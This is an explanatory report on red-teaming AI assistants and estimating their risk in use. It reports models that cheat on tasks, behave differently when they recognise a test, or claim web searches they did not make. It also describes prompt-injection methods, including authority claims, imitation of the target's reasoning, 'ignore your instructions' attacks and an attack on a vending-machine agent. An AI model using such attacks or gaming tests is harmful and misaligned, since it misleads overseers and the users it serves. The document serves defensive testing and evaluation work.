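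Stricter controls on what an agent may do can also stop attacks, but they can make the agent less useful. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B with three such controls around the model. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks were not adapted to the controls, so an attacker who adapted them could have succeeded more often.

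### Defending Gemini

Google DeepMind moved to automated attacks because Gemini, its family of models, was changing too fast for manual testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) traces the risk of prompt injection to Gemini's tools, some of which can reach users' data while others read material from strangers. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes searching for such weaknesses by hand as slow and inefficient. The company built a system that continuously attacks Gemini in realistic tasks to try to obtain sensitive information.

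Google DeepMind's team first tested defences that left the model unchanged. Some altered the text the model read, for example by paraphrasing untrusted text or marking it so that the model could tell it from the user's request (spotlighting). Others checked the model's inputs or outputs, using classifiers, filters for statistically unusual text, or a step in which the model reviewed its own work. Several defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks, but spotlighting and self-review were much less effective against attacks that adapted to them. The team concluded that defences tested only against static attacks give "a false sense of security".

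The company then trained the model on the attacks, a method called adversarial training. It assembled a large set of realistic scenarios containing effective injections found by the automated system, and trained Gemini to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's original request. Damianakis and Psounis add that Google DeepMind used a wide variety of attacks because a model trained on hand-written attacks may not resist new ones.

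Google DeepMind reports that the training significantly lowered the attack success rate without significantly harming performance on normal tasks. Its summary gives no figures for either result, so readers can't tell from it how often attacks still worked. The company says that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Damianakis and Psounis quote figures for a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood it in only 36%. The restricted attacker did better, which suggests that the general one had not searched that technique thoroughly. Even an adaptive test can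 overstate safety if the attacker stops exploring an effective technique too early.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Google DeepMind trained its model on successful attacks. OpenAI went further by training an attacker and its defenders against each other, a method called self-play. This produced GPT-Red, a model built to find prompt injections, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues describe the training as a repeated cycle.

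First, the software picks a task and one of several defending models. OpenAI made most of the tasks by adapting ordinary training exercises, such as researching a question on the web, handling email or writing code. The software then chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant content, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending private data elsewhere or deleting files.

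GPT-Red sees some of the context, typically including the user's latest message. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times and revise them, but only its final attack counts. Programs and other models check that attack against the limits, and it earns no reward if they reject it, for example because it is too long or doesn't match the format of the material it replaces.

If the attack is valid, the software plants it and the defender continues its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its task. Training then adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats.

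The reward rules exclude invalid attacks because GPT-Red could otherwise earn rewards by changing things that no real attacker controls. They also require defenders to do more than avoid harm, since a defender could do that by refusing to read email. OpenAI applied similar checks when GPT-Red tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot, such as rejecting attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

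In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often relied on a few tricks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model often failed against the others, which suggests the attacker was targeting weaknesses specific to each model. Its methods also became more complex. Early attacks told the target to ignore its instructions, while some later ones imitated the target's reasoning, so that the target treated the planted text as its own earlier conclusion.

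In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker needed to learn. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could revise its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on its recent GPT-5 models. According to its post *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI keeps the model internal so that outside attackers can't use it.

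### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-Red had not trained on those scenarios or goals. It found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because it had no special training as an attacker. When it had to write a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target first, though still not as well as GPT-Red. So GPT-Red's lead over people came partly from being able to practise and partly from training. OpenAI does not report matching the people and the models on time or cost, so the 84% and 13% are a poor guide to whether a budget is better spent on people or models. Wallace and colleagues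 also say the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each made three separate runs and could apply what it learned in one scenario to the next. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

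OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent. GPT-Red had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards. GPT-Red had practised on a close simulation before attacking the real machine. Few outsiders would have such a simulation, but the retailer's own testers could build one of its assistant and look for the same kind of weakness before anyone else does.

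### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's post. For GPT-5.6, it mixed attacks from the finished GPT-Red into the training and measured the result in several ways. The last row of the table comes from the post and is for a version called GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other rows come from Wallace and colleagues.

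| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, after training on the weaker half, plus whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks on the 2025 competition scenarios | GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on each model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
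| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Replay of existing attacks | None succeeded, after correction of one scoring error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Attacks from a version of the attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Direct attacks in the user's own messages | GPT-Red in settings kept out of training | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

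GPT-5.6's failure rate ranged from zero to nearly half, depending on the test. The test in the first row used attacks that OpenAI had selected for their strength, so its result doesn't mean that nearly half of ordinary attacks would work. Some of the test items were also ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which can make a perfect score impossible. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures to the retailer, and they would leave very different impressions.

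The perfect score against human attacks is the weakest evidence about new attackers, because it comes from replaying a fixed list of attacks that the people who wrote them never had a chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. The attacker in the second row, GPT-Red, did adapt, but its attacks had helped train the model. That test left out the other safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attackers using the same methods would probably succeed less often. The first row gives a buyer better evidence about unfamiliar situations because OpenAI kept whole kinds of task out of training, although it compiled those tests itself.

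A model can also become harder to attack because it is less capable or refuses more requests. OpenAI tested general abilities and refusals of legitimate requests, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. Together, the results are strong evidence that self-play made GPT-5.6 much more resistant to the kinds of attack that GPT-Red makes, but weaker evidence about its resistance to other kinds.

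### What automation misses

Finding harms that nobody has defined yet still takes human testers, because an automated attacker needs a goal that somebody has thought of. People chose the three aims for the vending machine, and in OpenAI's training the software set the goal and the place for the attack in advance. An automated loop could have found the gift rule that the retailer's assistant invented only if somebody had already suspected that the assistant might make up rules. A scorer set up to detect leaked orders would have rated the reply as good service.

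Automation also works best when software can check the result. A program can tell whether an agent sent a file or changed a price, which may be one reason so much of this work concerns prompt injection. Replies to people in distress or to medical questions still need the human and specialist judgement that Microsoft's testers relied on. When GPT-Red tried to obtain harmful answers, OpenAI used written criteria to score how close each reply came to the most harmful answer possible. If the criteria were poor, this process would produce thousands of wrong scores. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on obtaining harmful answers, and on attacks that use images or build up over several turns of conversation.

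The large developers still use people alongside their automated systems. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work across many requests. Human experts and external testers also looked for gaps. Google has specialised human teams attack the Gemini features in Workspace, its office software, to help discover new kinds of attack.

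An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat what works. Damianakis and Psounis counted how many of 34 known injection techniques each attacker used successfully on AgentDojo. The attacker that broke the most scenarios (84%) succeeded with 21 techniques, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI, their own program, succeeded with 31 techniques but broke only 43% of scenarios. It had an advantage in the count because they had built it to work through the same list of techniques. When they compared equal numbers of successes, its lead over the best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

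Repetition matters because developers train their models on these attacks. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added automated attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Similarly, Anthropic found that after early versions of one of its models were trained to recognise planted instructions in tool results, they became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in.

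The retailer can't use GPT-Red, but it doesn't need to train its own attacker. PyRIT and AutoPI are both free, and AutoPI needs no training and used about 96 hours of graphics-processor time for its 305,000 attempts. A sensible start would be to ask the returns desk and a few customers what could go wrong, then use the software to find out how many ways there are to make it happen. The testers should also read some of the conversations that the scorer passed, because it would pass a failure that nobody had thought to define.

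## What test results say about risk in use

Suppose the retailer runs an automated test that puts 1,000 questions about returns to the assistant and finds no invented rules in its answers. The manager who has to approve the launch wants to know how often customers will be given one. The test result limits how high that rate could plausibly be, but doesn't prove that it is zero.

### What a clean test rules out

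If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call that value of p the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the bound is about 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. One failure in the 1,000 trials would raise it to about 0.47%.

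The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what customers ask. If the retailer sends 200 wordings of the gift question, it mostly tests one gap in the policy 200 times, so the result gives far less evidence than 200 independent trials would. If it asks nothing about gifts, the bound doesn't cover gift questions.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5, working as a browser agent, resisted prompt injection in all 129 test scenarios. By the rule above, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2.3%. That limit applies only to similar scenarios, unless the 129 were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on the same model succeeded after 15 attempts.

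This method is impractical for very rare failures. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a firm would need three million trials without that failure.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives the earlier figure of 63%. The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt.

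In practice, p varies a great deal between situations. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With that p, the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success by the 25th attempt, but the reported figure was only 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment none of 200 attempts worked.

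A likely reason for the shortfall is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each scenario would break 43% of them, not the 63% the formula predicts. A manager who puts an average rate into the formula will therefore tend to overestimate how many scenarios are broken if the attacker doesn't learn. An attacker that learns, such as GPT-Red, can break more than the formula predicts.

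Using a separate rate for each scenario leads to the opposite mistake, because any scenario with no successes so far gets a rate of zero, as if no attack could ever succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how the chance of success varies across requests. They make n attempts at each harmful request and fit a curve (a beta distribution) to the numbers of successes, which gives them a parameter α. If a share S of the requests has succeeded at least once after n attempts, they predict that the share after N attempts will be 1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α. For example, if S is 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 84%.

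Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attacker, target model and scorer. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on data from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simpler method was off by 12.04 points, and its predictions were too low for 11 of the 12 combinations. They also found that ranking attacks by single-attempt results can give the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that only changes letters and capitals at random did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. All these results are for a tenfold extrapolation with attackers that did not learn from replies.

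### Correcting for the scorer

So far the arithmetic has taken the scorer's word for every failure. Two numbers describe how far a scorer can be trusted: sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable replies that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a 1978 formula by Rogan and Gladen to models that act as scorers:

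corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the retailer's scorer flags 5% of replies, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected failure rate is 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. The corrected rate is so much lower because more than half of the flagged replies are false alarms. Among 1,000 replies, the scorer flags 50: about 21 of the 23 real failures, and about 29 (3%) of the 977 good replies.

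To estimate the two percentages, people have to label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the scorer's. Small errors in these estimates matter a lot when failures are rare. In the retailer's case, a specificity of 98% would make the corrected rate 3.4%, and 95% would make it zero. If staff checked 200 good replies and found that the scorer had wrongly flagged six, the true specificity could plausibly be between about 94% and 99%, and the corrected rate between zero and about 4.5%. The retailer would do better to have staff check all 50 flagged replies, plus a sample of the others to look for missed failures.

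The formula also becomes unreliable if the scorer is little better than guessing, because the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a firm can reuse the two percentages for another model only if the scorer errs in the same way on both models. That is doubtful after an automated attack, since the attacker may have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

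A test with no recorded failures also needs correcting for failures the scorer missed. If the scorer misses one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 trials with no recorded failures rises from 0.3% to 0.33%.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

A failure rate doesn't show how many separate flaws remain. To estimate that number, the retailer can have two teams test the same version and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so it probably found a third of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 60. Between them the teams have found 40 different flaws, so about 20 are still undiscovered.

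This works if the teams search independently, every flaw is equally easy to find, and someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. The second condition rarely holds for red teams. *STAR* (2024) describes how testers drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially when they earn rewards for harms that are easy to identify. Suppose the assistant has 40 obvious flaws and 60 obscure ones, and both teams look only for the obvious kind. If one team finds 30 and the other 20, with 15 in common, they have found 35 different flaws and the estimated total is 40. The manager would conclude that five flaws remained, when there were 65.

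If the teams share habits, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the retailer instead told one team to test privacy and the other to test refunds, their findings would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high. It is safer to have both teams test the whole system but choose people with different backgrounds, and to treat the estimate as a minimum.

The system also has to stay the same between the two tests. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for ordinary software in which a security team records the flaws it finds but leaves them in place, to see whether the quality-assurance team finds them again. The estimate applies to code that isn't changing, and it becomes less useful if developers add new flaws faster than the teams can count the old ones. A retailer could run both tests on a saved copy while repairing the live assistant.

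### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Firms can sometimes estimate a failure rate before the failure occurs. A query that gets a safe reply today may get an unsafe one if asked 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p of an unsafe reply for each query in a test set. They then plot −log(−log p) for the ten queries with the highest probabilities against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The points fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line from the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000 gives a forecast for the worst in 100,000.

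Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst query, 72% of forecasts over all the sample sizes they tried were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Most of the tests also measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the chance of any reply that would help an attacker. In a smaller experiment with real sampled replies, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

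Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give any harmful reply. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then weight each of its replies, so that a harmful reply 100 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model would need. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, raise the failure rate in a similar way, using the difference that safety training made to a model's word probabilities. With about 1,000 labelled runs they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

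Angell and colleagues also showed how much a short test can miss. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each 10,000 times. Some of that rise may be scorer error, a limitation they acknowledge. A scorer that wrongly flagged an average of one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe. Plain refusals are easy to score, so the real error rate is probably lower, but people still need to read the flagged replies when counting very rare failures.

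These methods of making failures more common need access to the model's parameters, which a deployer usually lacks, but a deployer can do something similar by changing the mix of test questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) takes more samples from the inputs where failures cluster, then reweights the results to match real use. Suppose gift returns are 2% of the retailer's questions but half of its test. If the assistant fails on 10% of gift questions and 0.1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. The retailer must know the real share of gift questions, and it will still miss any cluster it didn't think to sample.

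Replaying real conversations avoids much of that guesswork. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed it, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as a forecast and later checked it against live use. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

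The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate on average than assuming each rate would stay as it had been for the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. They also note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

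The retailer could replay last month's conversations whenever its supplier offers a new model. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related practice at the financial firm Nubank, which simulates customer conversations using made-up responses in place of its internal tools' real ones. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and the tests have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank uses the results to screen out bad versions and bases deployment decisions on live outcomes. This seems wise, since a version that fails in 3% of conversations could still get through 100 without a failure.

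### Users and systems that differ from the test

Every calculation above uses test results to estimate risk in use. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries came from the same source, and that attackers would not adapt. But risk in use can differ from test results even if nobody is attacking. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst wording. Customers will find wordings that the retailer's testers didn't, so testing many wordings is more useful than repeating the same ones many times.

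The system can also change while keeping the same name. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The retailer's January results may therefore go out of date even if its supplier never replaces the model.

### When the model recognises the test

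A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones.

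What a model writes during a test doesn't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test settings and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but Opus 4.5 brought up the subject unprompted in 11.0% of runs and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%.

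A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a manager only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

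Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. During long tasks, all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark.

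A firm therefore can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin, since it doesn't know in advance whether recognition makes the model look safer or riskier. Developers could measure the effect for each model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes one such experiment from Anthropic's system card, in which suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The retailer can at least make its test questions resemble its customers' messages, including the typing errors and half-remembered order numbers.

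### From harmful output to harm

Even an accurate failure rate measures only how often an assistant gives bad replies, and not every bad reply causes harm. If a retailer's assistant invents a rule in 2,300 of 100,000 conversations (2.3%), and one in ten of those customers loses money by acting on it, 230 people are worse off. The retailer can estimate the number of invented rules by testing the assistant, but it can learn how many people lose money only by finding out what customers do.

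A model's test results can differ greatly from the risk it poses in use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run because leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, which raised fears that they could help novices acquire dangerous skills. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. One group, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

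Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that model help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

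The trial is good evidence that the models' high scores on written tests did not translate into a large advantage for these novices, but weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A firm also cannot apply the result to current models, which are far more capable, or to people who already have laboratory training.

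## Scenario exercises

Organisations use model tests and red teams to find failures in an AI system, and scenario exercises to find failures in the arrangements around it. The retailer could test its assistant repeatedly and still not know who may switch it off on a Saturday night. A scenario exercise could also reveal that two managers each think the other is in charge, or that nobody answers the supplier's emergency number at weekends.

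### Four forms

A tabletop exercise brings together people who rarely meet, and a facilitator questions them as an imagined emergency unfolds. ABA Banking Journal lists participation from outside the IT department among the benefits for banks, along with checking that teams know their roles. But participants only describe what they would do, so the exercise may not reveal that a manager who says "I'd switch it off" lacks the password.

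In a live drill, people carry out the task. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) gives the example of a hospital worker who only pretends to fetch a cupboard key, and so doesn't discover that nobody knows where it is. An AI deployer could have the duty manager switch off a test copy of the assistant. A drill can test a single task with a few people, while larger exercises bring in senior managers or outside organisations.

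In a premortem, held before launch, the team assumes the project has failed and each member writes down why. Some people find it easier to explain an imagined failure than to tell their manager the plan is bad. In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations of an event when they treated it as certain. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to judge a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Neither experiment tested whether plans improved this way work better. For AI, the experiments support using a premortem to collect possible failures and to question an optimistic launch plan, but not to estimate how likely each failure is.

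Structured hazard analysis is slower than a scenario exercise. Analysts map who controls what, then work through how each control could fail. This method depends less on somebody thinking of the right scenario, and it can show that someone has no way to get information they need.

### A bank's tabletop from start to finish

Suppose a bank's website assistant runs on a supplier's model. The assistant is allowed to explain fees, but only staff can refund them. At 18:00 on a Friday, the supplier updates the model, and the assistant starts telling some customers that the bank will refund their overdraft fees.

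The bank scenario involves no attacker, which is probably the more common situation. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media covered between 1988 and 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. The figure is only a rough guide, because those incidents predate today's chatbots and companies may keep attacks out of the news, but it is still a good reason not to base every exercise on a hacker.

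The bank first decides what it wants to learn: who can stop the assistant at a weekend, and how soon staff could identify the customers affected. It can take the general layout from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's exercise package for financial firms (CISA, 2024), which has blanks for the organisation's name and the date, but the bank has to write the events itself.

It then invites the people who would be on duty in a real incident: the assistant's owner, an engineer, the head of complaints, a lawyer, a press officer, the manager of the supplier's contract and the executive on call that weekend. Ideally the supplier sends its own staff; otherwise, somebody plays the supplier. A facilitator from another department runs the discussion, and two observers write down each decision, when the group made it, and every question nobody could answer.

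The facilitator reveals the story in stages:

| Scenario time | New information | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 10:00 | A branch forwards three complaints from customers asking for refunds that the assistant promised | Is this an incident, and who can declare one? |
| Saturday 10:40 | The engineer finds no change in the bank's own settings | Who contacts the supplier, and how? |
| Saturday 11:30 | The supplier says it updated the model on Friday and can't restore the old one before Monday | Should the bank switch off the assistant, block questions about fees or keep watching? Who decides? |
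| Saturday 13:00 | With the assistant off, callers wait 50 minutes | Should the bank call in more staff or restart part of the service? |
| Sunday 09:00 | A customer posts a screenshot, and a reporter asks whether the bank will pay | Will the bank honour the promises, and who may say so? |
| Monday 09:00 | The complaints team asks for a list of everyone affected | Who can search the conversations, and who informs customers and any regulator that needs to know? |

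The 13:00 message makes sense only if the group has switched the assistant off. If it hasn't, the facilitator instead reads out a message saying that 40 more customers have complained. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) found that most published cybersecurity exercises follow a linear script. A script with no branches is easier to run, but it can hide the consequences of a bad decision.

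The facilitator also asks for specifics. If someone says "we'd call the supplier", the facilitator asks which number they would call and whether anyone answers it on a Saturday. Facilitators can also give too much away. If this one hints at 10:00 that the model has changed, the bank won't learn whether its staff would have worked that out.

Some arithmetic makes the 11:30 decision more realistic. If the assistant has 6,000 conversations a day and promises a $35 refund in 2% of them, it will have made about 88 promises by 11:30 on Saturday. By 9:00 on Monday it will have made 315, worth about $11,000. The bank might spend more than that on extra phone staff if it switches the assistant off, so blocking only the questions about fees could be the better choice. But the bank doesn't yet know whether the update has broken anything else.

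Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm linked to the US intelligence agencies, says that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every system should have a short-term containment plan before deployment for what to do with it in the meantime. Brennen also lists nine topics for an incident policy, including who decides, how staff reproduce and verify the fault, and when to watch a problem instead of stopping it. The bank can check its exercise against that list. The bank may also discover during the exercise that it has no way to switch off the assistant. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that this would not be unusual.

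### The review and the repairs

In the after-action review, held while people still remember what they said, the group goes over what it expected to happen, what it decided, where it got stuck and why. In this case the assistant stayed on until 13:00 because the executive on call thought that only the head of IT could stop it. Blaming the executive would not fix the written procedure, which gave the head of IT that power because it was written for outages, not for a system that runs normally but gives wrong answers.

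Domestic Preparedness' *Creating a New Standard for Evaluating Tabletop Exercises* advises promising participants that the review will not assign fault or attribute remarks to them, so that they are more willing to admit gaps. That promise should cover the discussion but not the repairs, which need named owners:

| Finding | Action | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on duty could stop the assistant | Give the duty manager written authority and access | Head of operations | 14 days | Phone the duty manager on a Saturday without warning, and time how long it takes to switch off a test copy |
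| The supplier's contact works only on weekdays | Get an emergency number now, and negotiate notice of model updates | Supplier manager | 7 days for the number, 60 for the contract | Call the number on a Sunday |
| Staff couldn't list the affected customers | Build a search of saved conversations | Data manager | 30 days | Plant 20 false promises among test conversations and count how many the search finds |
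| Managers disagreed about honouring promises | Write a rule, with examples | Head of complaints | 21 days | Have two employees apply it separately to ten cases |
| The update reached customers untested | Run refund questions daily and after every known update | Assistant's owner | 30 days | Change the model in a test copy and see whether an alert goes off |

Each retest requires someone to carry out the procedure, because a reviewer who only reads documents might accept a new paragraph in the emergency plan even if the duty manager still lacks a working password. Someone other than the owner should close each action, and only after the retest succeeds. If the retest fails, the action stays open with a new date.

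### Working through the controls

A tabletop exercise covers one scenario, so the bank could rehearse the refund problem well and still be unprepared for a different one. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries, starts from the controls instead. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to the most advanced AI systems. According to Mylius, developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but do not describe a systematic way to identify hazards.

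STPA has four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They then map the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. A controller may be a person, team, program or AI model. In the third stage, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

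Mylius used an imagined AI company from an earlier paper by Korbak and colleagues. The company's researchers use an AI agent to write code and run experiments, but nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, so other models and people check its work. Mylius listed six losses and concentrated on the theft of intellectual property. The demonstration follows one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

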